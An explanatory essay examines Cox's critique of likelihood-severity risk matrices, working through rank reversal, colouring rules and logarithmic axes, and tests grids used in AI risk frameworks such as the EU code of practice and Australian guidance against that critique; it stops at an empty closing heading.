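# Cox's "What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?" and likelihood-severity grids for AI risk

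## What a risk matrix is and what Cox tested

A risk matrix is a coloured table in which an organisation rates hazards by how likely and how severe they are. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) shows mathematically that these tables reliably rank only a small share of the pairs of risks that people might compare, and that they sometimes rate the smaller of two risks higher. Highway builders, terrorism analysts and climate planners were using such tables when Cox wrote, and organisations that manage risks from AI use similar ones now.

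### How to build one

A risk matrix assigns a priority rating to each combination of a likelihood category and a severity category. Its builder first chooses the likelihood categories, usually four or five, from something like "rare" to "almost certain", and then the severity categories, from "negligible" to "catastrophic". The builder then rates every cell, usually by colouring it green for low priority, yellow for medium or red for high. Raters can then place each risk by picking a row and a column, and the cell where the two meet gives the risk its rating. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, insist on this order, with the cells coloured before any particular risk is placed. Otherwise a rater could colour a cell to suit the risk placed in it.

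NZTA's *Risk matrix*, guidance from New Zealand's transport agency, contains a typical grid. Each cell holds the likelihood score multiplied by the severity score.

| Likelihood | Negligible (1) | Minor (2) | Moderate (3) | Major (4) | Catastrophic (5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain (5) | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
| Likely (4) | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
| Possible (3) | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 15 |
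| Unlikely (2) | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Rare (1) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The rating decides who deals with the risk. At 20 or more the activity must stop until someone reduces the danger. A score of 10 to 12 is "high" and goes to a general manager, while 4 to 9 is "moderate" and goes to the manager of a business unit. At the bottom, work carries on under the existing controls. (The published bands for "low" and "moderate" overlap at a score of 4.)

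### Scores that give order only

The scores from 1 to 5 form an ordinal scale, meaning they show the order of the levels but not how far apart they are. On the NZTA grid, "likely" scores 4 and means one to ten times a year, while "unlikely" scores 2 and means once in 11 to 50 years. A likely event therefore has twice the score of an unlikely one but, by our calculation, is between 11 and 500 times as frequent.

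Multiplying two such scores therefore does not multiply the quantities behind them. For example, a minor spill that costs $4,900 to clean up and happens ten times a year scores 8, and so does a major spill that costs $25,000 and happens once in 50 years. Counting only clean-up costs, we calculate that the minor spills cost $49,000 a year and the major one $500 a year on average, an almost hundredfold difference.

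The choice of numbers can even change which risk ranks higher. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, lists several ways of numbering the same five categories, among them 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the doubling series 1, 2, 4, 8, 16. Each puts the categories in the same order, which is all an ordinal scale requires. Under the plain numbering, an almost certain event of negligible severity scores 5 and an unlikely event of moderate severity scores 6. Under the doubling series they score 16 and 8, which reverses their ranking. Krisper argues that multiplication has no meaning on such a scale. Replacing words such as "high" and "moderate" with digits only makes the multiplication look valid.

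Some matrix designers also add weights. Wall (2011), in *The Trouble With Risk Matrices*, reproduces a US Army grid that weights likelihood by 0.4 and severity by 0.6, and finds no justification for either figure.

### The test and the four charges

According to the biographical page *Tony Cox*, Cox heads Cox Associates, an applied research company in Denver, has a doctorate in risk analysis from MIT and has been editor-in-chief of *Risk Analysis*, the journal that published the paper. Two standards had encouraged many organisations and consultants to adopt risk matrices: *MIL-STD-882C*, the system safety standard that the US Department of Defense issued in 1993, and *AS/NZS 4360:1999*, a general guide to risk management from Australia and New Zealand. Yet Cox found little research that rigorously checked whether matrices improved decisions. *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, a later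 pair of online experiments with 2,699 participants, still describes earlier empirical work as scarce, and it found that a matrix does not always convey risk information better than plain text.

Parts of the military standard's widely copied grid were chosen loosely. In *Evolution of MIL-STD-882E*, McAllister and Turner trace matrices in this family of standards to an appendix of the 1984 edition, and the numerical limits on likelihood to the 1993 edition. They say the limits were "done by committee". The committee had too few categories to go down by a factor of ten each time, so it jumped from one in a thousand to one in a million, a figure that seemed "unapproachable". As a result, one "remote" hazard can be nearly a thousand times as probable as another. One of the two sample grids in *MIL-STD-882C* gives each cell its own index from 1 to 20, assigned "somewhat arbitrarily", instead of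 multiplying scores, because products such as 2 × 6 and 3 × 4 are equal and hide information that matters for setting priorities.

Cox's test compares a matrix's ratings with quantitative risk, which is likelihood (or frequency) multiplied by severity. If one hazard has a larger product than another, its rating should not be lower, and ideally it should be higher. This is a modest requirement because it concerns only order. Vatanpour and colleagues observe that most users assume a matrix meets it.

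Wall would dispute measuring risk by the product of likelihood and severity, though not to defend matrices. He argues that risk also depends on how much the decision maker minds each outcome, so someone who dreads catastrophe may sensibly rank a rare disaster above a frequent nuisance with the same product. This objection is fair if severity is measured in dollars or litres. It loses most of its force if the severity scale already measures how bad the outcome is for the decision maker, because the product then includes that dread. Either way, a grid that deliberately departs from the product needs a stated reason.

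Against this standard Cox brought four charges:

1. **Poor resolution.** Typical matrices can compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards both correctly and unambiguously.
2. **Errors.** A matrix can give the higher rating to the smaller risk, and where frequent harms tend to be mild and severe ones rare, its users can do worse than chance.
3. **Poor allocation of resources.** The ratings are not enough to tell an organisation how to divide its money among countermeasures.
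4. **Ambiguous inputs and outputs.** Placing a risk takes subjective judgement, and two users can reach opposite ratings of the same risk.

Much of the poor resolution comes from what Cox called range compression, where risks of very different sizes receive the same rating. The two spills that both score 8 are invented, but Vatanpour and colleagues found a real case when they put Canadian data on infections from blood transfusions into a matrix. The rating "low" covered quantitative risks from 0.003 to 3, a thousandfold range. Part of that spread comes from severity values, which they assigned by judgement in powers of ten, but much of it comes from frequencies that differ by several orders of magnitude.

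Rank reversal, in which a matrix rates the smaller of two risks higher, is a more serious fault than a tie, because a user who sees a tie at least knows that the matrix has not settled which risk is larger. Krisper retells an example of Cox's that uses *MIL-STD-882C*. One leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour. Another spills ten pounds once a week. Both arguably belong in the top frequency category, which has no upper limit. The one-ounce spill has negligible severity and is rated medium, while the ten-pound spill has marginal or critical severity and is rated high. Over a week, however, the first leak loses 52.5 pounds of fuel and the second loses 10.

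Cox's conclusion is milder than his paper's title. His abstract advises using risk matrices with caution and "only with careful explanations of embedded judgments". Krisper, building on the same results, argues for avoiding them altogether.

### Counting the pairs on a small grid

The smallest useful grid, with two rows and two columns, shows where these failures come from. *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management*, a post explaining the paper on Eight to Late, a blog about organisations and analytics, uses this grid. Likelihood and severity each run from 0 to 1, and the line between "low" and "high" falls at 0.5 on both. A risk rates low if it is low on both axes, high if it is high on both, and medium otherwise. Suppose risks are spread evenly over the square, with likelihood and severity independent of each other.

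Each cell covers a quarter of the square, so if two risks are drawn at random, each has a 25% chance of rating low, a 50% chance of rating medium and a 25% chance of rating high.

- One is low and the other high with probability 2 × 0.25 × 0.25, or 12.5%. (The 2 is there because either of them may be the low one.)
- They tie with probability 0.25² + 0.25² + 0.5², or 37.5%.
- One is medium and the other is not with probability 2 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 50%.

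The ratings always put a low-high pair in the right order, since every product in the low cell is below 0.25 and every product in the high cell is above it. They give no order for a tied pair, so using them to choose between the two risks is no better than choosing at random. They can reverse the order when one risk is medium and the other is low or high. For example, a risk with likelihood 0.9 and severity 0.1 rates medium, but its product of 0.09 is smaller than the 0.16 of a risk with 0.4 on both axes, which rates low.

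By our calculation, the ratings reverse about 17% of medium-low pairs. We can write the low risk as uv/4 and the medium risk as s(1 + t)/4, where u, v, s and t are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1. The order is wrong whenever s is smaller than uv/(1 + t). Because s is evenly spread, the probability of that is the average of uv/(1 + t). The average of uv is 1/4 and the average of 1/(1 + t) is the natural logarithm of 2, so the probability is their product, about 0.173. The same method gives about 2% for medium-high pairs.

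| Ratings of the two risks | Share of random pairs | Order according to the ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Low and high | 12.5% | Always right |
| Equal | 37.5% | None |
| Medium and low | 25% | Wrong for about 17% of these pairs |
| Medium and high | 25% | Wrong for about 2% of these pairs |

Overall, again by our calculation, the grid orders about 58% of all pairs correctly, ties 37.5% and reverses about 5%, which is much better than guessing. Cox's first charge therefore depends heavily on the word "unambiguously". Most medium pairs come out in the right order, but a user who sees only the colours cannot tell which ones, and the colours guarantee the order of just 12.5% of all pairs. With independent risks, then, the grid's main weakness is that it gives too little information, and outright error is a smaller problem.

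### One risk, two careful raters

The count above assumes that everyone knows which cell a risk belongs in. Cox's fourth criticism is that this assumption fails for any hazard with uncertain consequences, even when the raters are careful.

Two raters using the NZTA grid can agree on every figure for an incident and still score it differently. Suppose an incident happens about once every five years and costs $10,000 to fix nine times in ten and $500,000 one time in ten. The first rater scores the usual outcome. A $10,000 loss is moderate and the frequency is "possible", so the score is 3 × 3 = 9, a moderate risk for the business unit. The second rater scores the average loss of $59,000, which is major, so the score is 3 × 4 = 12, a high risk for the general manager. Neither has made a mistake, because the severity axis takes only one value and the incident has two possible losses.

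NZTA acknowledges this difficulty with the example of a derailment, which scores 9 if the rater pictures moderate property damage and 5 if the rater pictures a death, because the death is much less likely. It generally advises using the scenario with the highest score, although an organisation may choose to focus on the gravest consequence instead. *MIL-STD-882C* defines severity by the worst credible mishap. Any of these rules would bring two raters' scores closer together if both followed it. But each rule is a decision about how much weight to give an unlikely disaster, and the colour of the cell doesn't show that decision. Cox wanted users to explain embedded judgements of this sort. Rating by the average has a further problem, because a rater who can work out the average and also knows the frequency could multiply the two and skip the matrix.

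Tighter definitions help more when the disagreement is only about words. Vatanpour and colleagues reproduce a list of limitations in which the International Organization for Standardization concedes that the scales are hard to define unambiguously and that raters tend to differ significantly. The likelihood axis has this problem too. Wall cites research in which people treated probabilities from zero to about 5% as indistinguishable from zero, and many of the rare, catastrophic risks a matrix is supposed to flag lie in that range.

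## When a matrix reverses the order of risks, and whether redesign helps

When likelihood and severity are independent, the two-by-two grid puts only about 5% of pairs in the wrong order. It can do far worse when they are negatively correlated, so that frequent harms tend to be mild and severe harms rare. Vatanpour and colleagues expect this pattern in many, if not most, of the settings where people use matrices, because risk management has already made the most serious hazards less frequent.

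### How a grid can do worse than a coin

Cox showed the problem on the same grid, with the line between low and high at 0.5 on both axes. He supposed that frequency equals a constant minus severity, so worse harms happen less often. If the constant is 0.75, a risk with frequency 0.35 and severity 0.40 rates low, and its quantitative risk is 0.14. A risk with frequency 0.15 and severity 0.60 rates medium, although its quantitative risk is only 0.09.

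Any other low-medium pair on this line would come out the same way. If severity is s, the quantitative risk is s(0.75 − s), which rises from zero to a peak of about 0.141 at s = 0.375, then falls back to zero. The low cell covers the middle of the line, where s runs from 0.25 to 0.5 and the risk is at least 0.125. The medium cells cover the two ends, where the risk is below 0.125, so every medium risk is smaller than every low one.

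This is what Cox meant by "worse than useless". Suppose severities are evenly spread along the line. By our calculation, four-ninths of random pairs contain one low and one medium risk, and the ratings put every one of those pairs in the wrong order. The two risks in every other pair have the same rating. Someone who followed the ratings and tossed a coin for ties would pick the larger risk about 28% of the time, compared with 50% for someone who tossed a coin for every pair.

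This result depends on where the risks lie on the grid as well as on the negative correlation. If we raise the constant to 1.25, the correlation is just as strong, but the line passes through the high cell instead of the low one, and every high risk is larger than every medium one.

### Twelve infections in donated blood

Vatanpour and colleagues asked whether real hazards cause the same trouble. They chose infections that patients can catch from transfusions, because past tragedies with HIV and hepatitis C had led to careful estimates of how common each infection was. The 12 infections ranged from HTLV, a virus found in fewer than one in a million Canadian donors, to Epstein-Barr virus, found in 90%. They gave each infection a severity between 10 and 100,000, using criteria from Britain's National Health Service. The rank correlation between frequency and severity was −0.81, where −1 would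 mean the two rankings were exact opposites.

Despite that correlation, the matrix put the real infections in the right order. Epstein-Barr virus was rated medium, with a quantitative risk of 90, and the largest risk among the infections rated low was 3, for TT virus, which is common and mild. The matrix did show a different fault, range compression within the low rating.

However, none of the 12 infections had both a middling frequency and a middling severity. Vatanpour and colleagues fitted a curve to the data and used it to generate four hypothetical points in that gap. A rank reversal appeared only when these points were included. Two of them rated medium with risks of only 0.21 and 0.50, while TT virus rated low with a risk of 3 according to the data and 10 according to the curve.

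We think this reversal is due more to how that grid was coloured than to matrices in general. TT virus is in a green cell for frequencies above 0.1, where a severity of 10 makes every risk larger than 1. The two generated points are in yellow cells where, by our calculation, every risk is smaller than 1. Recolouring the cells would therefore have removed the error.

Vatanpour and colleagues think matrices can start a useful discussion about what might go wrong, and they do not want organisations to abandon them. They conclude that a matrix should "inform, but not drive" decisions. They also advise users to consider how frequency and severity are likely to correlate in their field and, where data exist, to calculate some risks quantitatively and compare the results with the matrix's ratings.

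### Cox's rules for colouring a grid

Cox also worked out how to colour a grid to avoid at least the worst errors. He set three requirements, which Eight to Late explains.

- Weak consistency: every risk in a red cell must be larger than every risk in a green cell. This allows errors that involve yellow cells.
- Betweenness: if likelihood and severity rise together, the rating must not jump from green to red without passing through an intermediate colour.
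- Consistent colouring: ideally, equal risks would always get equal ratings. No grid can achieve that, so Cox asks for it only at the extremes. A cell is red if it holds risks as large as those in other red cells and none as small as those in a green cell. The rule for green is the mirror image, and a cell that overlaps with both, or lies between them, gets an intermediate colour.

These requirements rule out most colourings. In particular, a red cell can never share an edge with a green one. The proof uses equal-risk curves, each of which joins all the likelihood-severity pairs with the same quantitative risk. With severity running across the grid and likelihood running up it, these curves slope downwards, because a more severe harm must be less likely for the product to stay the same. If a green cell and a red cell shared an edge, the equal-risk curve through the middle of that edge would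 cross from one cell into the other, because the edge is vertical or horizontal and the curve is neither. Some points in the green cell would then lie above the curve and have larger risks than the points in the red cell that lie below it, which would break weak consistency.

For example, suppose the top left cell of the two-by-two grid is green and the top right cell is red. A risk with severity 0.49 and likelihood 0.9 is green, with a product of 0.44. A risk with severity 0.51 and likelihood 0.6 is red, with a product of 0.31.

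Red cells are also impossible in the bottom row and the left column if the bottom left cell is green. The axes start at zero, so every cell in that row and column contains risks arbitrarily close to zero. A red cell there would contain risks smaller than some in the green corner.

Cox's theorem combines all three requirements. Every cell in the left column and the bottom row must be green, and no cell in the next column or the next row may be red. (The second part follows from the rule about edges, since every cell in the second column touches a green cell in the first.) For a three-by-three grid with three colours, only one colouring remains:

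| Likelihood | Low severity | Medium severity | High severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Green | Yellow | Red |
| Medium | Green | Yellow | Yellow |
| Low | Green | Green | Green |

Even this grid can rank two risks in the wrong order. With three equal bands on each axis, it rates a risk with likelihood 0.3 and severity 1 green (product 0.30), but a risk with 0.4 on both axes yellow (product 0.16). The colours guarantee the order only when one risk is green and the other red. By our calculation, such pairs make up 12.3% of all pairs if likelihood and severity are independent and evenly spread, slightly less than the 12.5% on the two-by-two grid. The grid also rates every unlikely catastrophe green, which many organisations would find hard to accept.

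Cox's proofs assume that risk changes smoothly along both axes, but in some systems it doesn't. Glen Alleman, drawing on experience with crewed spaceflight, commented on the Eight to Late post that a propulsion system may be either fine or fatal. Green and red cells can reasonably touch in such a case, and the post's author agrees that the theorem doesn't cover it.

### Logarithmic axes

The theorem's treatment of rare catastrophes depends partly on linear axes, which suit few real hazards. If five equal bands divide the probabilities from 0 to 1, events with chances of one in ten and one in a million both fall in the lowest band. In *Improving risk matrices*, Levine (2012) instead proposed logarithmic axes and a new scheme for rating the cells. He showed with a hypothetical example that such a grid better separates hazards whose risks differ enormously.

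A logarithmic axis gives equal space to equal ratios, and each of its categories often spans a factor of ten. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so equal-risk curves become straight diagonal lines, and the designer can colour the cells along those diagonals. For example, a cell for events with a yearly probability of 1% to 10% and a loss of $10,000 to $100,000 covers average yearly losses from $100 to $10,000. One step down and one step to the right, the probability is ten times smaller and the loss ten times larger, so the range is the same and the cell should have the same colour. Colouring by diagonals would have prevented the reversal in the blood study.

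When each band on a grid spans an order of magnitude, the scores need to be added, not multiplied. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* includes a shipping example that adds a frequency index to a severity index, so the total behaves like the logarithm of the risk. With multiplication, a rare catastrophe would score 1 × 5 = 5 and a possible, moderate event 3 × 3 = 9, although both add up to 6 and their cells cover the same range of risk. By our calculation, multiplication therefore underrates risks that score high on one scale and low on the other, including rare disasters.

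Straight lines do not remove the problem, because they still run diagonally while the cells have vertical and horizontal edges. The UK Ministry of Defence notes that risk varies by a factor of 100 within a single cell when both axes use order-of-magnitude bands, so the ranges of risk in neighbouring cells overlap. In the cell described above, a 9% chance of losing $90,000 costs $8,100 a year on average. In the cell to its right, a 1.1% chance of losing $110,000 costs only $1,210, although that cell should have the same rating or a higher one. If risks are evenly spread on the logarithmic scale within each cell, we calculate that two such neighbours put 1 in 24 pairs of risks, one from each cell, in the wrong order. Cells two diagonals apart don't overlap, so a grid that gave each diagonal its own rating would misorder risks only between adjacent ratings.

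Eight to Late's author argued in a 2012 comment that Cox's arguments still apply to logarithmic axes, because risk is still likelihood multiplied by severity. This is right about shared edges. On those axes, the lines of equal risk are diagonals that slope downwards and cross every edge, so the same proof shows that a red cell can't share an edge with a green one.

It is wrong about the bottom row, because that proof needs an axis that reaches zero, and a logarithmic axis never does. Suppose a grid has five order-of-magnitude bands on each axis, with yearly probabilities from 1 in 100,000 up to 1 and losses from $1,000 up to $100 million. Average losses in the bottom left cell run from one cent to $1 a year. Those in the bottom right cell, which holds the rare catastrophes, run from $100 to $10,000 a year. By our calculation, the designer could colour that cell red without breaking weak consistency,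 as long as no green cell contains average losses above $100 a year.

This exception applies only if the lowest likelihood band has a lower limit. Many grids define that band as "less than" some figure, so it includes probabilities arbitrarily close to zero and again cannot contain red cells. For example, the lowest likelihood category in the UK's National Risk Register, a government list of threats to the country, was "less than 0.2%".

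Another option is to replace the cells with a continuous diagram. Goerlandt and Reniers (2016), in *On the assessment of uncertainty in risk diagrams*, review proposals of this kind, including advice from the safety researcher Nijs Jan Duijm to plot each risk on logarithmic scales. Two risks that would have shared a cell would then no longer look identical. A single point can make an estimate look more certain than it is, so Duijm suggests drawing a box around the estimate's probable range. This takes more work than choosing a row and a column, because someone has to estimate the numbers and their uncertainty.

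### Can people read the redesigned grids?

A logarithmic grid helps only if its users understand that each step multiplies the risk. Holly Sutherland and three colleagues tested this in two online experiments, reported in *How People Understand Risk Matrices*. Their participants matched the UK population by age and sex, and most had little experience with matrices. Everyone saw hypothetical flood risks on scales modelled on the National Risk Register, where each likelihood category is five times the one below. They answered 18 comparison questions, such as which of two risks had the larger reduction in likelihood.

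The first experiment, with 1,426 people, compared a short text with three grids: a standard one, one with square cells, and one whose cells grew larger towards the top right. Average scores were 7.21 for the text, 7.60 for the standard grid, 7.20 for the square cells and 7.75 for the growing cells. Only the growing cells produced a statistically significant improvement over the text, of about half a question.

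In the second experiment, 1,273 people saw either text, a standard grid or a grid with growing cells. The researchers also varied the labels on the scales. Some people saw the levels numbered 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and others saw 1, 5, 25, 125, 625, which displays the fivefold steps directly. Finally, the explanation of each level appeared either in a separate legend or as part of the grid or text. These were the average scores out of 18:

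| Labels | Explanation | Text | Standard grid | Growing cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | Separate legend | 7.23 | 7.60 | 7.40 |
| 1 to 5 | Built in | 7.09 | 7.84 | 8.36 |
| 1 to 625 | Separate legend | 10.91 | 10.32 | 10.10 |
| 1 to 625 | Built in | 9.19 | 10.86 | 11.05 |

The labels made by far the largest difference. People who saw 1 to 625 averaged 10.39, against 7.61 for those who saw 1 to 5. The effect size was 0.41 in Cohen's f, which compares the spread between groups with the spread within them. The choice between text and the two grids had an effect of only 0.09, below the 0.1 that the researchers had treated as small when they planned the study. The effect of the labels was still 0.34 when the researchers removed the questions that asked "How many times more likely is risk A than risk B?", which people might have answered just by reading the new labels.

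Text with the new labels and a separate legend scored 10.91, almost as high as the best grid. Most of the improvement therefore came from showing the size of the steps, which doesn't require a matrix. Each display contained only one or two risks, though, so a grid might be more helpful for someone comparing dozens. Participants who already knew matrices also did comparatively well with the standard design, so professionals may gain less from a new one.

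Even with the best version, people got about seven of the 18 questions wrong. Because the questions tested how well people read the scales, higher scores don't show that the grid puts risks in the right order. Two neighbouring cells can cover overlapping risks even when a user reads every label correctly.

The group later studied colour, and Sutherland and Protopopescu report in the leaflet *Can you use risk matrices to make rational decisions?* that people preferred actions that moved a risk from one colour to another. Highly numerate people, who are also the most likely to use matrices at work, were the most likely to show this bias. The leaflet doesn't give the size of the effect. It recommends leaving colour out when the aim is to inform people rather than persuade them.

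This bias could waste money. On a grid with order-of-magnitude bands, cutting a yearly probability from 9% to 1.1% removes 88% of the risk but leaves it in the same cell. Cutting it from 1.1% to 0.9% removes only 18%, yet moves the risk down a row and perhaps into a new colour. If both measures cost the same and the harms are equally severe, a manager who wants the colour to change would choose the second, which reduces the risk much less.

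## Likelihood-severity grids in AI risk management, tested against the critique

Governments and researchers now apply risk matrices to AI. The harm a wrong rating can do depends on what people use the rating to decide. Cox's objections are most serious for rare catastrophes, which some AI grids place in a cell that covers risks ranging from negligible to enormous.

### Where AI frameworks use grids

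The European Union accepts risk matrices from the developers of the most advanced AI models but does not require them. This policy appears in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a code of practice that helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act. The Commission released the code as a voluntary tool on 10 July 2025, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The experts who led the drafting expected the chapter to concern only about 5 to 15 companies.

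Companies that sign it agree to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm to society from the most capable models. They can express the estimate as "a risk score, risk matrix, probability distribution, or in other adequate formats", in words or in numbers. There are three examples:

- a score in words, such as "moderate" or "critical"
- a matrix in words, such as "unlikely" for probability and "high" for impact
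- a matrix in numbers, with a range of percentages and a range of damage in euros.

The two matrix examples avoid part of Cox's critique because they keep probability and severity separate. A regulator who compares an unlikely, high-impact risk with a likely, low-impact one can see that their order is unclear. Rank reversal arises only when someone turns each pair into a single colour or score, as in the first example. The numerical matrix is the most informative of the three because readers can calculate the range of quantitative risk. For example, a 1% to 10% chance of €1 million to €10 million in damage means an average loss between €10,000 and €1 million.

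A matrix also doesn't settle whether a company may release a model. For that decision, the European Commission asks companies to define measurable tiers based mainly on a model's capabilities, with a safety margin. Companies may add risk estimates to those tiers. A misleading matrix could still distort the decision, but less directly than with the NZTA grid, where the score determines who has to act.

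NIST, the US national standards institute, defines AI risk as a composite of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences. It advises organisations to document the likelihood and magnitude of each impact, and to choose an impact scale that they apply uniformly to all their AI systems. The scale can be red, amber and green, or it can involve simulations or econometric methods. A coloured impact scale is only one axis of a matrix, so an organisation can follow this advice without building a grid.

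Some governments prescribe a likelihood-severity grid for AI risk. Saudi Arabia's national framework sets risk levels with a matrix of probability and impact, according to Alriyadh Daily's *SDAIA Introduces National Framework for Managing AI Risks*. The Australian Government Architecture's *AI impact assessment tool* page lists an impact assessment as mandatory for many federal bodies when their use of AI falls within government policy. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Guidance for the artificial intelligence impact assessment tool* (2025) tells officials to choose a likelihood and a consequence for each category of risk, then look up the rating in a matrix.

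### Cox's rules and an Australian grid

The Digital Transformation Agency's *Risk assessment for use of AI* contains a five-by-five grid. If we number its consequence levels from 1 (mildest) to 5 (worst), its bottom three rows rate them as follows:

| Likelihood | Levels rated low | Levels rated medium | Levels rated high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible | 1 | 2 and 3 | 4 and 5 |
| Unlikely | 1 and 2 | 3 and 4 | 5 |
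| Rare | 1 to 3 | 4 and 5 | None |

If the axes start at zero, Cox's theorem requires every cell in the bottom row to be rated low and no cell in the row above to be rated high. This grid breaks both rules, apparently to give severe consequences more attention, but none of its high cells shares an edge with a low cell.

It could satisfy weak consistency, Cox's requirement that every high risk exceed every low one. Suppose five equal bands divide each axis from 0 to 1. By our calculation, the largest low risk in these rows (0.4 × 0.4) and the smallest high risk (0.2 × 0.8) both equal 0.16. The medium cells are less reliable. A risk with likelihood 0.01 and severity 0.9 rates medium, while one with 0.39 on both axes rates low, even though its product is about 17 times as large (0.152 compared with 0.009).

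The Digital Transformation Agency also asks officials to explain every rating and to be clear about their assumptions and uncertainties. Cox similarly advised users to explain the judgements embedded in a matrix. An explanation can show why an official chose "rare" over "unlikely", but it cannot correct the order in which the grid then ranks the risks.

### The advice to AI companies

Researchers have also recommended risk matrices to companies that build frontier AI. In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) reviewed ten techniques from industries such as finance, aviation and nuclear power. They wrote for companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide variety of cognitive tasks. They "strongly recommend" three of the ten, including risk matrices.

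They focused on techniques that can account for events with low probability and high impact. This makes their choice of matrices surprising, because such events are where grids have the most trouble. The limitations they list are real, but they are different ones:

- People have to make value judgements when they decide which harms are equally severe and how to weigh severity against likelihood.
- A rating depends on how finely someone describes a risk, because splitting one risk into several gives each part a lower likelihood or severity.
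- The scales are ordinal, so two risks in the lowest priority class need not add up to one in the next class.

The list omits rank reversal, so a company that relied on this account would know not to add ratings together but would not know that a risk rated medium might be smaller than one rated low. Koessler and Schuett do say that the ten techniques will not be enough for catastrophic risks from AI, and they advise companies to use several together.

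### One AI grid, worked through

*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) describes a risk matrix in enough detail to test it. The catalogue covers eight of the ten techniques that Koessler and Schuett reviewed, in text that standards writers can copy freely. Its matrix scores likelihood and severity from 1 to 5 and multiplies them, so that developers can concentrate on the risks with the highest scores. For example, a likelihood of 1 could mean a chance below 1%, and a likelihood of 5 a chance above 90%. A severity of 1 could be a mild inconvenience to the user, and a severity of 5 a death or more than $10 million in damage.

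With these definitions, a near-certain inconvenience scores 5 × 1 = 5, and a 0.9% chance of a death scores 1 × 5 = 5. A risk with likelihood 3 and severity 2 scores 6 and outranks both. The error can be large. If this third risk is a 50% chance of losing $1,000, its average loss is $500. A 0.9% chance of losing just over $10 million has an average loss of about $90,000, or 180 times as much, but gets a lower score.

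The top severity category causes larger errors because it has no upper limit. One death and a million deaths both score 5 for severity. A 95% chance of one death therefore gets the maximum total score of 25, while a 0.9% chance of a million deaths gets 5. By our calculation, the expected deaths are 0.95 for the first risk and 9,000 for the second. If everyday AI failures tend to be mild and catastrophes rare, likelihood and severity are also negatively correlated, which Cox found very damaging to risk matrices.

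Adding the scores works when both axes have order-of-magnitude bands, but it would help only partly here because the two scales have steps of very different sizes. Likelihood rises by a factor of 90 between the top of level 1 (1%) and the bottom of level 5 (90%). If mild inconveniences cost up to $100, severity rises by a factor of 100,000 between the same two points. If the levels in between are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, each step up in likelihood multiplies the risk by about 4.5, and each step up in severity multiplies it by about 46. A summed score would therefore have to weight each severity step about two and a half times as heavily as a likelihood step.

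The example also leaves out the period and the number of people that a likelihood covers. A 0.9% chance per year of one death among all of a product's users means an average of one death every 111 years. A 0.9% chance of death for each of a million users means 9,000 deaths on average. Both could score 1 × 5. Koessler and Schuett recommend specifying the period, but a product with millions of users also needs a rule for counting the people exposed.

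The warning about splitting risks also applies here. Suppose a model could cause a death in six mutually exclusive ways, each with a 0.9% chance. Their combined chance is 5.4%, which is at least level 2 and gives a score of 10 or more. Listed separately, each scores 5, so a developer could halve the highest score on its list without making the model any safer.

Gipiškis and colleagues offer these definitions as examples and deliberately don't say when to use each technique. A developer could choose better boundaries, but multiplying the scores would still cause problems, and so would any top category that starts at a single death and has no upper limit.

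### The conflict over rare catastrophes

Koessler and Schuett propose two changes that would raise the priority of catastrophes. They would add a "global" category at the top of the severity scale and, because catastrophic risks from AI are so uncertain, weight severity above likelihood. In their example, a global harm with the third-highest likelihood gets top priority, while a "major" harm, two severity levels lower, gets only second priority even at the highest likelihood.

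Whether this weighting makes the ranking more accurate depends on the size of the steps. If every step on both axes is a factor of ten, the two cells in their example cover the same range of quantitative risk. Ranking one above the other is then a choice to give catastrophes more weight than multiplying likelihood by severity would. If each step is instead a factor of 46 for severity and 4.5 for likelihood, the risk from the global harm would be about a hundred times larger, and the weighting would correct the scale.

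Cox's proof that the least likely row must be green assumes that severity has a maximum and that the lowest likelihood category reaches zero. An AI grid may not meet either condition, so the theorem may not rule out the change. To see what happens in each case, we can apply weak consistency to the cell for the least likely, most severe risks, assuming that the grid has both green and red cells elsewhere.

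| Lowest likelihood category | Top severity category | Possible colours for the cell |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches zero | Has an upper limit | Green or yellow |
| Reaches zero | Has no upper limit | Yellow only |
| Has a lower limit | Has an upper limit | Any, depending on the limits |
| Has a lower limit | Has no upper limit | Yellow or red |

The cell for the lowest likelihood and highest severity cannot be red if its likelihood range extends to zero, as in Cox's bottom row. It cannot be green if severity has no upper limit, because it then contains risks larger than some red ones. The grid from Gipiškis and colleagues has both features, so the cell can only be yellow. That rating is nearly uninformative, because it covers both a one-in-a-billion chance of a single death and a 0.9% chance of a million deaths.

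Whether severity has an upper limit is partly an ethical question. Severity is limited if a company counts only deaths among people alive today. Koessler and Schuett use one trillion deaths as an example of a possible outcome. That is more than a hundred times the current population, so the example makes sense only if future people also count. Koessler and Schuett acknowledge that comparing catastrophes depends on such ethical questions.

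A designer could avoid the dilemma by splitting the bottom likelihood category into bands with lower limits and the top severity category by number of deaths. Raters would then need to judge whether a catastrophe has, say, a one-in-a-thousand or a one-in-a-million chance of happening, although a grid was attractive because that information was missing. Koessler and Schuett warn that such likelihoods may be very hard to estimate and that expert forecasts may be highly speculative.

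When likelihood is too uncertain, they propose replacing it with vulnerability, rated high, medium or low. Vulnerability depends largely on whether controls exist and how well they work. A company can inspect its own controls, so this rating has a firmer basis than a guess about the probability of a catastrophe. But vulnerability doesn't measure how often attacks or dangerous situations occur. Two equally vulnerable systems would get the same rating even if criminals targeted one every day and the other once a decade. Such a grid can show where defences are weak, but it no longer estimates quantitative risk, so we can't use Cox's test to check whether its ranking is right.

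### Reasons to keep grids, and one government that moved away

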